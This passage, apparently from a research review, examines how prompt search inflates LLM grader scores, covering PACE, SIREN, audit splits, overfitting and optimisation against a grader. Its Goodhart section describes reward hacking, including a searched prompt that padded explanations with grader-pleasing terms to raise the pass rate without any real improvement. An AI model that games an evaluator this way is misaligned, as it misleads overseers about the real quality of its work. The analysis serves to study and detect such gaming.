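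The searches above used greedy acceptance, which keeps any edit that raises the measured score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test based on betting that requires stronger evidence. The program starts with a stake of 1 and looks only at the items where exactly one of the two prompts is right. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the new prompt is right and by 0.5 when the current prompt is right. If the stake reaches 20, the program accepts the edit. If the items run out first, it rejects the edit. When an edit is no better than the current prompt, the chance that the program accepts it is at most 5%, even though the program can stop early.

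ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen models with 40 selection items. In some runs, the starting prompt contained a planted harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement among many noisy edits. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run on maths problems, and 30% to 42% of them didn't raise accuracy on 120 fresh items. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In runs where there was no planted instruction and the models answered with some randomness, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no benefit. The useless changes weren't always harmful, since in the runs with the planted instruction the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with the same accuracy gain under both rules.

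The 5% limit applies to each decision, not to the whole search. If a program tests 100 useless edits, it may accept five of them on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds once the program picks the best of several candidates before the test, or reuses items from round to round.

The test also rejects many real improvements. An edit can pass only if it wins at least eight more items than it loses. On the shop's 60 selection answers, that means a measured improvement of at least 13 points, so a rule that truly adds 3 points would almost never pass.

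Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules over whole searches. McNemar's test, like PACE, looks only at items where exactly one prompt is right, but uses an ordinary 5% significance level. Another rule, select-then-confirm, picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The third uses results from an earlier pilot to estimate how harmful and how varied the edits tend to be. If the errors are independent, it accepts an edit only when the measured gain exceeds

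threshold = −μ × e² / s²

where e is the standard error of the measured gain. The threshold rises when edits are usually harmful, when measurements are noisy and when candidates differ little.

None of these rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 selection items, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points behind it on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points behind, though both gaps could be due to chance. McNemar's test lowered true accuracy on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points because it also rejected most of the good edits.

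The stricter rules had looked better than greedy acceptance on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28 and PACE by 0.02. Lock-in might explain why the advantage disappeared over whole searches, since an inflated current score already makes greedy acceptance stricter. The main study didn't test PACE, so the evidence against using it over whole searches is indirect.

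### Reporting an honest score after a search

The simplest remedy is to report the chosen prompt's score on the audit split. Fang and colleagues advise using 10% to 20% of the labels to write prompts, 40% to 60% to choose among them and 20% to 30% for the audit. They also recommend fixing the list of candidates before selection, because changing a prompt after seeing its selection score brings the bias back. The shop would then use 80 to 120 of its 200 labelled answers for selection instead of 60. With 100, the expected inflation for 20 equally good prompts with a correlation of 0.5 would fall from about 6 points to about 5.

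An audit on unused items removes the bias, but a small audit is imprecise. Hu and Tang scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 unused items, which took a tenth as many evaluations as a 16-item search. The gains reported by those searches were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit's average error was zero, but single estimates were typically off by 5.7 points. The true gains averaged 6.2 points, so the audit could easily miss a real gain or show one that didn't exist. With 128 items, the typical error was 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

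Shrinking each reported gain according to an estimate of h_w² from the search's own logs required no new labels and removed most of the average bias, but it left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points for particular combinations of model and task. An estimate made from the selection items can't remove the luck that all the candidates share on those items.

#### SIREN

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, want to know how well a whole procedure of searching and then deploying works on new items. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has produced a final shortlist of prompts, and uses a separate pool of labelled items:

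1. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on one half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
3. Score every prompt on the other half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat this for several random divisions, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

A bootstrap then randomly reweights the items 2,000 times to produce a confidence interval. Unlike an ordinary interval around the winner's score, this one accounts for uncertainty about which prompts should get the most weight.

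The weight of a prompt with score s is proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. In the main experiments τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, so a prompt that scored 90% got only about 6% more weight than one that scored 84%. The result is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist and can understate the performance of the single prompt a developer deploys. Zhang and colleagues prefer gradual weights because picking a single winner makes the intervals less reliable when prompts are nearly tied. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value in as few as 89.8% of cases with a single winner, and in 93.7% to 96.0% with gradual weights.

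Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions, using two search methods and 11 open-weight models. Choosing and scoring the winner on the same items gave average results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN came within 0.2 points of it. The reference uses SIREN's own gradual weights, so part of that gap exists because the winner really is better than the average prompt. When they instead chose the winner on one half of the items and scored it on the other, over ten splits, scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they reused the items. This difference is a fairer estimate of the inflation, though it may include a small loss from choosing on only half of the items. It is much smaller than the inflation in Hu and Tang's searches, as one would expect when choosing once from a finished shortlist.

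An ordinary audit is a more direct way to measure how good a chosen grader prompt is. SIREN is more useful for comparing search methods or deciding whether a longer search is worthwhile.

#### Checking a gain against luck

A developer with no unused labels can at least check whether luck alone would produce a gain as large as the reported one. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, do this for GEPA and for SkillOpt, a program that edits a file of written advice for the model. Their rough formula for the expected gain from luck is

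noise scale = (σ_Δ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ_Δ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item score differences between the chosen and starting prompts, n is the number of items and k is the number of candidates. For small k this is too high. With four candidates, √(2 ln k) is 1.67, while the correct multiplier for independent errors is 1.03.

Their simulation is more accurate. It takes the item-by-item differences, subtracts their average to remove any true gain, and resamples them with random signs to imitate k useless candidates. It keeps the best of these and repeats the process 20,000 times. The table gives the results, in points, for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, and on MATH-500.

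| Search | Reported gain | Median gain from luck | 95th percentile from luck | Gain on test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The two searches on MATH-500 showed the same gain, but SkillOpt made 20 attempts on 50 items, while GEPA fully scored only three candidates on 100. Only GEPA's gain was larger than luck would normally produce, and it was the only one of the four gains that clearly carried over to the test items.

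Four searches are too few to validate the check, and a large reported gain can still disappear. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its HotpotQA selection items but lost 3.2 on the test. Giummarra and colleagues didn't simulate that run, but selection noise alone probably doesn't explain such a large reversal. The advice file started at 0.620 on the selection items, while the plain prompt scored 0.82 on the test items, so the two evaluations may also have differed in other ways.

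### How far this applies to graders

These experiments all tuned prompts for tasks such as solving maths problems or sorting messages, and none tuned a grader. The same arithmetic applies to graders, because each verdict is marked right or wrong against its label, as the answers in these tasks are. TREC and Banking77 are especially close to grading, since in both the model reads a text and picks a label from a fixed list.

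The size of the inflation is less certain to carry over to graders, and only measurements on graders can establish it. The closest match for the shop's 60 selection answers is Hu and Tang's 64-item searches, where inflation averaged 5 to 12 points, depending on the model and task. A shop that tries only a few closely related prompts should expect less.

Developers who start from a careful rubric have little room for real improvement, so most of a reported gain may be luck. When Hu and Tang started their searches from strong prompts and selected on 16 items, the reported gains were 12 to 25 points, but the true gains were no more than about 4.

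The inflation looks larger in kappa than in percent agreement. If chance agreement stays at 58.8%, the shop's 20 equally good prompts all have a true kappa of 0.61. The winner's 93% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.83, and even the 90% expected with correlated errors gives 0.76. Specificity is noisier still, so a search that aims mainly to catch unsupported answers can inflate its score much more by chance.

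A grader that gives different verdicts on repeated runs adds more luck to a prompt's score. Fang and colleagues suggest running each prompt several times and averaging its agreement with the human labels. Averaging reduces this randomness, but it doesn't make the 60 anchor answers more representative of the answers outside the set.

A prompt can also win by reproducing errors in the human labels. If the staff mislabelled a few selection answers at random, the prompt's score will drop on the audit split, where those errors don't recur. But if the staff made the same kind of mistake throughout, the audit labels contain it too, and the score will stay high.

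## How well tuned graders agree with people on new items

Results differ on how much of a tuned grader's improvement lasts on new items. In one study, the same prompt still worked well with four graders but did badly with the fifth, the one its developers had used for tuning.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had language models turn short lists of facts into sentences in four languages. LLM graders scored how faithful each text was to the facts, from 1 to 5. The researchers scored 540 texts themselves and revised the grader prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview closer to their scores. They then froze the prompt, scored another 108 texts and ran five graders on both sets.

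| Grader | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 new texts | Exact agreement, tuning | Exact agreement, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

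Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, and the other graders' results support this. Those graders should also have done worse on the new texts if the texts were simply harder, but they didn't. The revisions targeted DeepSeek's mistakes, so only DeepSeek's agreement on the 540 texts was likely to be inflated.

The size of the fall is much less certain. Exact agreement dropped by 6.7 points, but with only 108 new texts the margin of error is about 10 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Weighted kappa fell much further because it counts large misses heavily. In the full study, DeepSeek and Kimi differed by four points on 3,337 texts, often because they disagreed about whether a text was in the right language. A few such texts could change kappa a lot in a sample of 108.

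Picking a prompt that scored well by luck probably explains little of the fall. Choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts on 540 texts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, would raise exact agreement by only about 3 points. If the fall is real, most of it probably comes from rules that fit particular texts. Even then, tuning may have helped DeepSeek. Comparing the original and tuned prompts on the new texts would show whether it did.

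The choice of grader changed the study's main result. The researchers tested whether models write less faithfully when given false facts. False facts lowered faithfulness by 0.049 points on Kimi's scores and 0.177 on DeepSeek's.

### A large fall on a tiny sample

Wahi saw an even larger fall in agreement for the grader that rates code from 1 to 5. It gave exactly the reference score for 12 of the 15 code directories used for tuning (80%), but for only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). The full set includes the 15, so the grader matched 16 of the other 39 (41%). If both groups were equally easy to grade, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

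But elsewhere the paper calls the tuning set a "10-case subset". If the 80% means 8 out of 10, its 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%, which includes 51.9%.

The labels for the two groups also come from different sources. Senior engineers scored 15 directories, and a model tuned on their scores labelled the other 39. The model's scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. If they were never off by more than one point, they differed from the engineers' about 30% of the time. Even a grader that always matched the engineers would then match only about 70% of the model's labels. Some of the drop in agreement may therefore come from the change in labelling rather than from overfitting.

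Wahi also ran six rounds of tuning on all 54 directories.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for code with memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
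| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The rewrites in rounds 2 to 5 never raised exact agreement above its starting level. In round 6, the rubric stayed the same, but the grader had to write its reasons before its score. This order lets the reasons influence the score instead of only justifying it afterward.

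Five extra matches are weak evidence for this explanation, though it is plausible. The clearest result these totals allow is that the change improved five directories and spoiled none. If each change were as likely to be bad as good, all five would go the same way one time in 16. The gain over the original rubric is three matches. Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by one case at most, so the gain is probably more than run-to-run noise, but it might not appear on another 54 directories.

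### Gains that lasted

Shahidi and colleagues had the strongest success so far with a rubric grader for code changes, whose pi rose from 0.36 to 0.60 on 85 new changes after tuning. Even with the pass mark that worked best on the tuning split, the original prompt rejected four times as many good changes as the tuned prompt while catching about as many failures. The tuned prompt's pi was 0.27 to 0.30 higher than this version's in each of three repeat runs, with a 95% interval above zero, but all three runs used the same 13 failures.

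The pass-or-fail grader's gain also looks real, though it is less certain. In its one run on the new changes, the tuned version caught every failure the original had caught, plus three or four more.

Harada and colleagues' rubrics also did well on new essays. In both projects, the labels contained information that the starting prompt lacked.

The gain in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* is much less secure because it was measured on only ten answers. Alignment with the majority verdicts of five experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Each answer received four scores, such as one for completeness, and each score could be 0, 0.5 or 1. The gain therefore amounts to a net five of the 40 scores moving half a point closer to the experts' scores.

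The starting alignment of 0.80 on ten answers is also puzzling, because it means 16 half-point misses, exactly as many as the paper counts in its full set of 30. Either the ten test answers contained every disagreement, or the two figures measure different things. The experts also often disagreed with each other on some qualities. One judged that the system fell short of its intended scope in one answer, while another judged that it did in 13 of 30.

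### Examples, GEPA and fine-tuning compared

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tried three ways of teaching the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to score medical answers as physicians do: putting five scored examples in the prompt, searching for a better prompt with GEPA, and fine-tuning the model's weights. All three methods used the same training cases, usually 20% of the total, and the researchers tested the graders on the rest.

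Fine-tuning raised agreement with people on all five tasks, but neither prompting method helped consistently. Adding examples improved agreement on some tasks but lowered it from 76% to 67% on consultation notes. GEPA lowered it from 72% to 63% on questions about managing patients.

| Task (test items) | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published cases (669) | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
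| Diagnostic reasoning (185) | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Patient management (258) | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes (248) | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Diagnosis, emergency cases (719) | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

The percentages are the share of scores that differ from the physicians' by at most one point on the two diagnosis tasks, and by at most 10% of the maximum score on the others. The figures in brackets are weighted kappa. Fine-tuning did not clearly improve agreement on emergency cases, where the percentage rose but kappa fell.

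GEPA had very little training data for the management task, which has only five patient cases. The researchers used one case to write prompts and another to choose among them. A prompt that fits two patients can easily fail on others. GEPA also maximised average closeness to the physicians' scores, whereas the reported results count only scores within 10%.

The test set is smaller than it looks because its 258 management items come from three patient cases and its 185 diagnostic-reasoning items come from four. Many physicians and models answered each case, so the results are better evidence about new answers than about new patients.

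Fine-tuning can overfit too. Most answers in the training data had high scores, so Buckley and colleagues repeated the rarer low and middle scores during training. Without this step, kappa on consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the grader favoured the most common scores.

They advise developers to fine-tune a grader if its agreement falls short, but a different model may work as well. Without tuning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% agreement on diagnostic reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 84% on patient management, and both did better than the fine-tuned grader. But Claude reached only 28% on diagnostic reasoning, so developers have to check each model on each task.

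Omar and colleagues also found uneven results from using examples and GEPA with small open-weight graders. They measured agreement in panels where the grader replaced one person. On a hate-speech dataset, adding examples raised agreement for all six graders, including from 0.29 to 0.43 for Qwen3 8B. GEPA raised it by 0.05 or 0.06 for three of them and made no difference to the others. On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgements, GEPA changed agreement by at most 0.04. Adding examples lowered agreement for Gemma 3 12B from 0.24 to 0.13.

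### Starting from an expert's prompt

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* provides the cleanest test of a search that starts from a careful prompt. Its models classified sentences from German constitutional rulings, a task close to grading. An expert wrote a prompt for each of seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence argues from the wording of a law. GEPA then searched for a better version of each prompt for each of four models. The study used the test set only once, at the end.

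| Model | Average F1, expert prompts | Average F1, GEPA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 79.2 |

Across the 28 combinations of model and question, GEPA's prompt scored higher in 13, lower in 14 and the same in one. On the question about arguments from a law's context, it raised MiniMax M3's score by 15 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by almost 16. These changes may be mostly noise, because the test set for that question had only 30 positive examples and the 95% intervals for single scores are often 25 to 30 points wide.

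On one type of argument, those from the legislature's intentions, GEPA's prompts scored 5 to 13 points higher than the expert's in all four models. This may be a real improvement, but all four results come from the same 30 positive examples, so an unusual sample could have favoured GEPA's prompts each time.

The search had little room to improve on the expert's prompts, which already stated the criteria behind the labels and gave worked examples. It also had little data. For most questions, it used 40 labelled items, about ten of them positive, to choose among prompts. Finally, GEPA maximised accuracy, while the study reports F1, so some prompts may have improved in a way the results don't show.

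### What an overfitted prompt contains

Copied cases are the easiest form of overfitting to spot. If a prompt quotes one of the shop's labelled answers, with its order number and date, the grader will mark that answer correctly but may be no better at marking others. Wahi therefore requires every new example to use invented text with names and dates removed, and to state the principle it illustrates. An LLM reviewer also rejects edits that copy about ten or more consecutive words from a tuning case or mention an identifier found in only one case.

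Narrow rules are harder to recognise because some specific rules are correct. Wahi gives the example of a limit on contract length, which belongs in the prompt if a professional standard sets it, but not if the search inferred it from three failing contracts that happened to exceed it. The rule could have the same wording in both cases. The shop can apply the same test. "Fail any answer that promises a return after 30 days" follows from its policy, but "Fail any answer about headphones that doesn't contain the word 'unopened'" fits a few labelled answers and would reject a correct reply that said "still sealed".

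Prompt search can also fit a prompt to one labeller's habits. Suppose the employee who labels the shop's answers fails any reply that doesn't name the policy document, although the labelling guide doesn't require it. The search will probably add this habit to the prompt as a rule, and only a second labeller is likely to expose it. The German study is limited in this way because one person labelled all its sentences.

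Faulty labels can make a prompt search remove good rules. In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, a bug recorded some clauses as acceptable although reviewers had written that they broke the rules. The system correctly flagged a contract with missing tax clauses, but its answer counted as an error because the label was wrong. The search then deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

### Limits on edits and frozen holdouts

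Wahi's program limits how fast special cases can build up by rejecting any edit that changes more than two instructions or adds more than one example in a round. The model that wrote the edits was told it could make up to four changes and add up to three examples, so the program sometimes rejected edits that followed the model's instructions. In about 50 rounds, the limit on examples blocked two edits. Nobody tested the blocked edits on new cases, so it isn't clear whether the limit prevented any overfitting.

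The program checks the result directly on a frozen holdout. It splits the cases once, at the start, keeping the same share of passes and failures in each part. The models that diagnose mistakes and write edits receive only the training cases. After each round, the program records only the pass rate on the held-out cases. It raises a warning if the training score rises while the held-out score doesn't.

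Wahi's best example is a set of 100 contract cases, with 81 for training and 19 held out. The search tuned a prompt for the contract task, not for a grader. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones, and Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and a difference of one case would have made the held-out gain 5.3 or 15.8 points. The result is therefore consistent with either an improvement that carries over fully to new cases or one that mostly doesn't.

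Most of Wahi's other holdouts had four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points. The program skips the holdout for sets of fewer than 20 cases.

### When tuning helps and when it fits noise

Tuning has worked best where the starting prompt left out much of the standard and the labels could supply what was missing. A low starting score alone is not a good reason to expect improvement. The code grader in Wahi's six rounds started at 46%, yet rubric rewrites didn't help. In one case, it identified code that silently discarded every error but treated this as a strength, labelling it "defensive". More instructions to look carefully wouldn't correct that misjudgment, because the grader had already found the relevant code.

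Sometimes the model limits agreement more than the prompt does. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tried four prompts with GPT-4o mini on 234 human-labelled items, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with an explicit rubric. None matched the kappa of 0.72 that a Qwen model reached. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, all four other graders agreed with people better than DeepSeek did, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek. It is therefore sensible to try another model before starting a long prompt search.

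A prompt tuned on one model may not suit another. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA to tune prompts for science and maths questions on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the largest gains were on that model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, handwritten prompts did better than the tuned ones on both sets of questions. These prompts were for answering questions, not grading, but developers who change a grader's model should still retest its prompt.

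A prompt can also lower agreement on one criterion without lowering the average. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) added five labelled examples per criterion to the prompts of four small graders and tested them on 44 cases. Agreement rose by 5 to 12 points for three of them. The fourth barely changed overall, but its agreement rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. The exact sizes are unreliable with so few cases, but such swings are a good reason to check each criterion separately.

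A gain in agreement is worth pursuing only if it exceeds the random variation between runs. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) revised a grader prompt about 50 times with the help of an AI agent, and kappa with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But the same prompt's kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so the researchers tested one change at a time and didn't pursue small movements in kappa. They also read the grader's reasons and rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason, a problem that agreement figures would not have revealed.

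The size of the audit split also limits how small an improvement the shop can detect. Suppose the staff run the old and new prompts on the same 60 audit answers. If the new prompt corrects five verdicts and gets none newly wrong, the result just misses the usual 5% significance level. To reach it, the new prompt would have to correct six and get none newly wrong, a gain of 10 percentage points.

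## What happens when prompts, outputs or models are optimised against the grader

A grader can agree well with human labels on the audit split and still be a poor target for optimisation, because the anchor answers come from the system as it was when staff collected them. Optimisation then shifts the system towards outputs that the grader mistakenly scores highly.

On the shop's anchor set, the grader passed 18 of the 60 unsupported answers. Suppose most of those 18 left out a condition, like the reply about the headphones. The developers now tune the chatbot to raise the share of answers that pass. Answers that omit a condition pass easily, so the tuned chatbot writes more of them. Of its next 200 answers, 120 are supported, 70 omit a condition and 10 are unsupported for other reasons. The grader still passes 90% of the supported answers, but it also passes all 70 that omit a condition.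 It fails only 10 of the 80 unsupported answers.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader passes | 72% | 89% |
| Answers that are supported | 70% | 60% |
| Agreement with people | 84% | 59% |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.125 |

The grader is the same and would still show 84% agreement if rerun on the anchor set. But the chatbot now mostly fails in a way that was uncommon when the staff collected the anchors.

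### The proxy gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the proxy gap as

proxy gap = average score from the grader − average true quality

with both on the same scale. In the example, the gap grows from 2 points to 29, so tuning added 27.

A gap between the grader's score and true quality is harmless if it is the same for every output, because raising the score still raises true quality. The clearest sign of trouble is a score that rises while true quality falls. Developers can detect this only with a measure of quality that the optimiser isn't using.

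*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how such a gap can grow. The 2026 paper models a grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias depends on features of the output, such as its length or how much it flatters the user. Noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but a bias always rewards the same features, so a system can learn to produce them.

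Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the resulting pattern in 2022 using reward models, which learn from examples of people's preferences to score outputs. They optimised against one reward model and measured quality with another, called the gold reward model. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising past a certain point lowered the gold score. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, but it let the researchers track quality throughout.

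Quality can rise and then fall, but Wahi notes that it can also keep improving, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which outputs the grader's errors favour.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law in 2018, and all of them can affect a grader.

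Regressional Goodhart comes from noise, as in the winner's curse. If a chatbot writes four equally good replies, one gets the top score by chance.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs fails for unusual ones. The shop's usual answers may be better supported when they quote more of the policy. An answer that copies the whole policy contains no unsupported claims, so it passes, but it doesn't help a customer who asked about headphones.

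Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. The shop's chatbot may name a policy document mainly when its search tool has found the right one. If the grader gives credit for naming a document, the developers can raise the score by telling the chatbot to name one every time, but the search tool won't find the right document any more often.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with different goals. Suppose the shop pays an outside firm according to the share of answers marked SUPPORTED. The firm can test different phrasings on the grader and keep those that pass, whether or not customers get accurate information. A search program can find the same phrasings by trial and error, even though it has no such motive.

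### Tuning a prompt to please the grader

Developers can run prompt search on the system being graded instead of on the grader. Wahi did this with a system that reviews contract clauses, using an LLM grader to check whether the system's explanation of each problem matched a human reviewer's. The search produced a prompt that wrapped every explanation in a fixed passage full of terms that made the grader more likely to pass it. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects didn't change. Reviewers who understand a problem tend to use the right terms for it, so the terms normally accompany good reasoning. Inserting them automatically doesn't improve the reasoning, which makes this a case of causal Goodhart.

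The exact size of the jump is uncertain. The suites that used this check had at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, and 80.0% can't be a share of 13. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two rates must cover different numbers of cases. Part of the gain may also have come from correcting earlier grading mistakes, because the grader had failed at least one sound explanation for lacking an expected phrase. Neither point changes the main finding that the score rose sharply with no improvement in finding defects.

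A search can also go wrong when the grader correctly applies a faulty standard. One of Wahi's searches deleted correct tax rules because some clauses were mislabelled. A more accurate grader would not have prevented this, so the remedy was to check the labels or have a person read the edit.

Wahi's program has an LLM reviewer read each edit, which creates another target to optimise against. When the reviewer rejects an edit, the model that wrote it receives the objections and can try again up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that these retries can produce edits that pass review without improving the system. This is a good reason for the program's fixed checks to overrule the reviewer.

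### Whether the gains carry over to other graders

Scoring answers with a second grader may reveal that a prompt only exploits the first grader's errors. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Swiss law exam questions in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They tuned prompts for four answering models, using written feedback from either a lenient grader, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. They used 60 questions to generate the feedback and 240 to choose among prompts. Both graders then scored answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

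| Answering model | Tuned on lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned on strict, scored by lenient | Tuned on strict, scored by strict | Tuned on lenient, scored by strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 2.31 | 3.40 | 7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 1.00 | 2.79 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.21 | 4.72 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 5.77 | 5.97 | 12.06 |

Prompts tuned on the lenient grader transferred better. For three of the four models, they even scored higher with the strict grader than the prompts tuned on it. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the graders' feedback. The strict grader's feedback was mostly about things the answers shouldn't have included, and the resulting prompts contained many narrow prohibitions and references to particular statutes. The lenient grader's feedback was more often about omissions, which led to general advice on how to structure a legal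 answer.

This is weak evidence for choosing lenient graders in general. The study compared only one pair of graders, which differ in more than strictness, and ran each search with a single random seed.

A score gain that transfers from one grader to another may not mean the answers are better, because both graders could reward the same superficial feature. All the improved answers the researchers reviewed were longer than the originals, and neither grader marked them down for it. The researchers found these answers more detailed and legally plausible, but they looked at only ten questions, chosen because their scores had risen most.

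*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that optimisation can bring real improvement. It applied GEPA, the search method that keeps a varied pool of prompts, to an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The score was zero if the answer was wrong and otherwise depended on the citations. The search used 24 tasks for feedback and 24 for selection, and the test used 500 tasks on topics that appeared in neither group.

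On the test tasks, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two more searches with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112. In the first search, the gain on the selection tasks was 0.202, about two and a half times the gain on the test tasks, so reporting only that figure would have overstated the improvement.

Nearly half of the words in the winning prompt were questions and answers memorised from the feedback tasks. This material doesn't seem to have helped, because the prompt gained only 0.090 on those 24 tasks, about as much as on unseen topics. The useful part was general advice, such as checking that a cited page supports the specific claim.

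Memorised answers can't explain the gain because the topics were unseen, but the same graders scored the new tasks, so their errors could carry over too. One part of the score avoids this problem because a program, not a model, checked whether each cited address existed in the collection. The share that existed rose from 0.827 to 0.913 on 200 test tasks. Scores from an outside grader, Claude Opus 4.8, also rose, by 0.129 compared with 0.069 from the original graders, though on only 12 tasks. These checks suggest that the improvement was at least partly real.

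The kind of feedback also mattered. The average result on new tasks was a gain of 0.075 when the model that wrote the edits saw separate comments on each quality, and a loss of 0.021 when it saw only a single overall score. Each condition had only two searches, so the exact figures are unreliable. But specific comments give the model something to fix, whereas with a single score it has to guess what raised the score.

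### Choosing the best of several outputs

Developers can also leave the system's prompt unchanged, have the system write n replies to each question and use the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n selection, can only return replies that the system would sometimes have written anyway, which limits how much the system's behaviour can change.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures such a change. It is 0 if the probability of every output stays the same, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Wahi quotes a bound for best-of-n that Beirami and colleagues established:

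KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the limit is 0.64 for four replies, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000, so it rises slowly. A developer also knows it in advance.

A small divergence can still do a lot of harm. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's replies contain a fault that makes the grader score them above all replies without it. With four replies to choose from, the chance that at least one has the fault is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. With 64 replies it is about 73%, so the shop would send customers a faulty reply most of the time.

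Selection can also fail because the grader can't tell which of several similar replies is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then measured how much selection helped:

recovery = (chosen reply − random reply) / (best reply − random reply)

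Each term is an average reference score. Recovery is 0% if the grader does no better than random choice and 100% if it always picks the best reply. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

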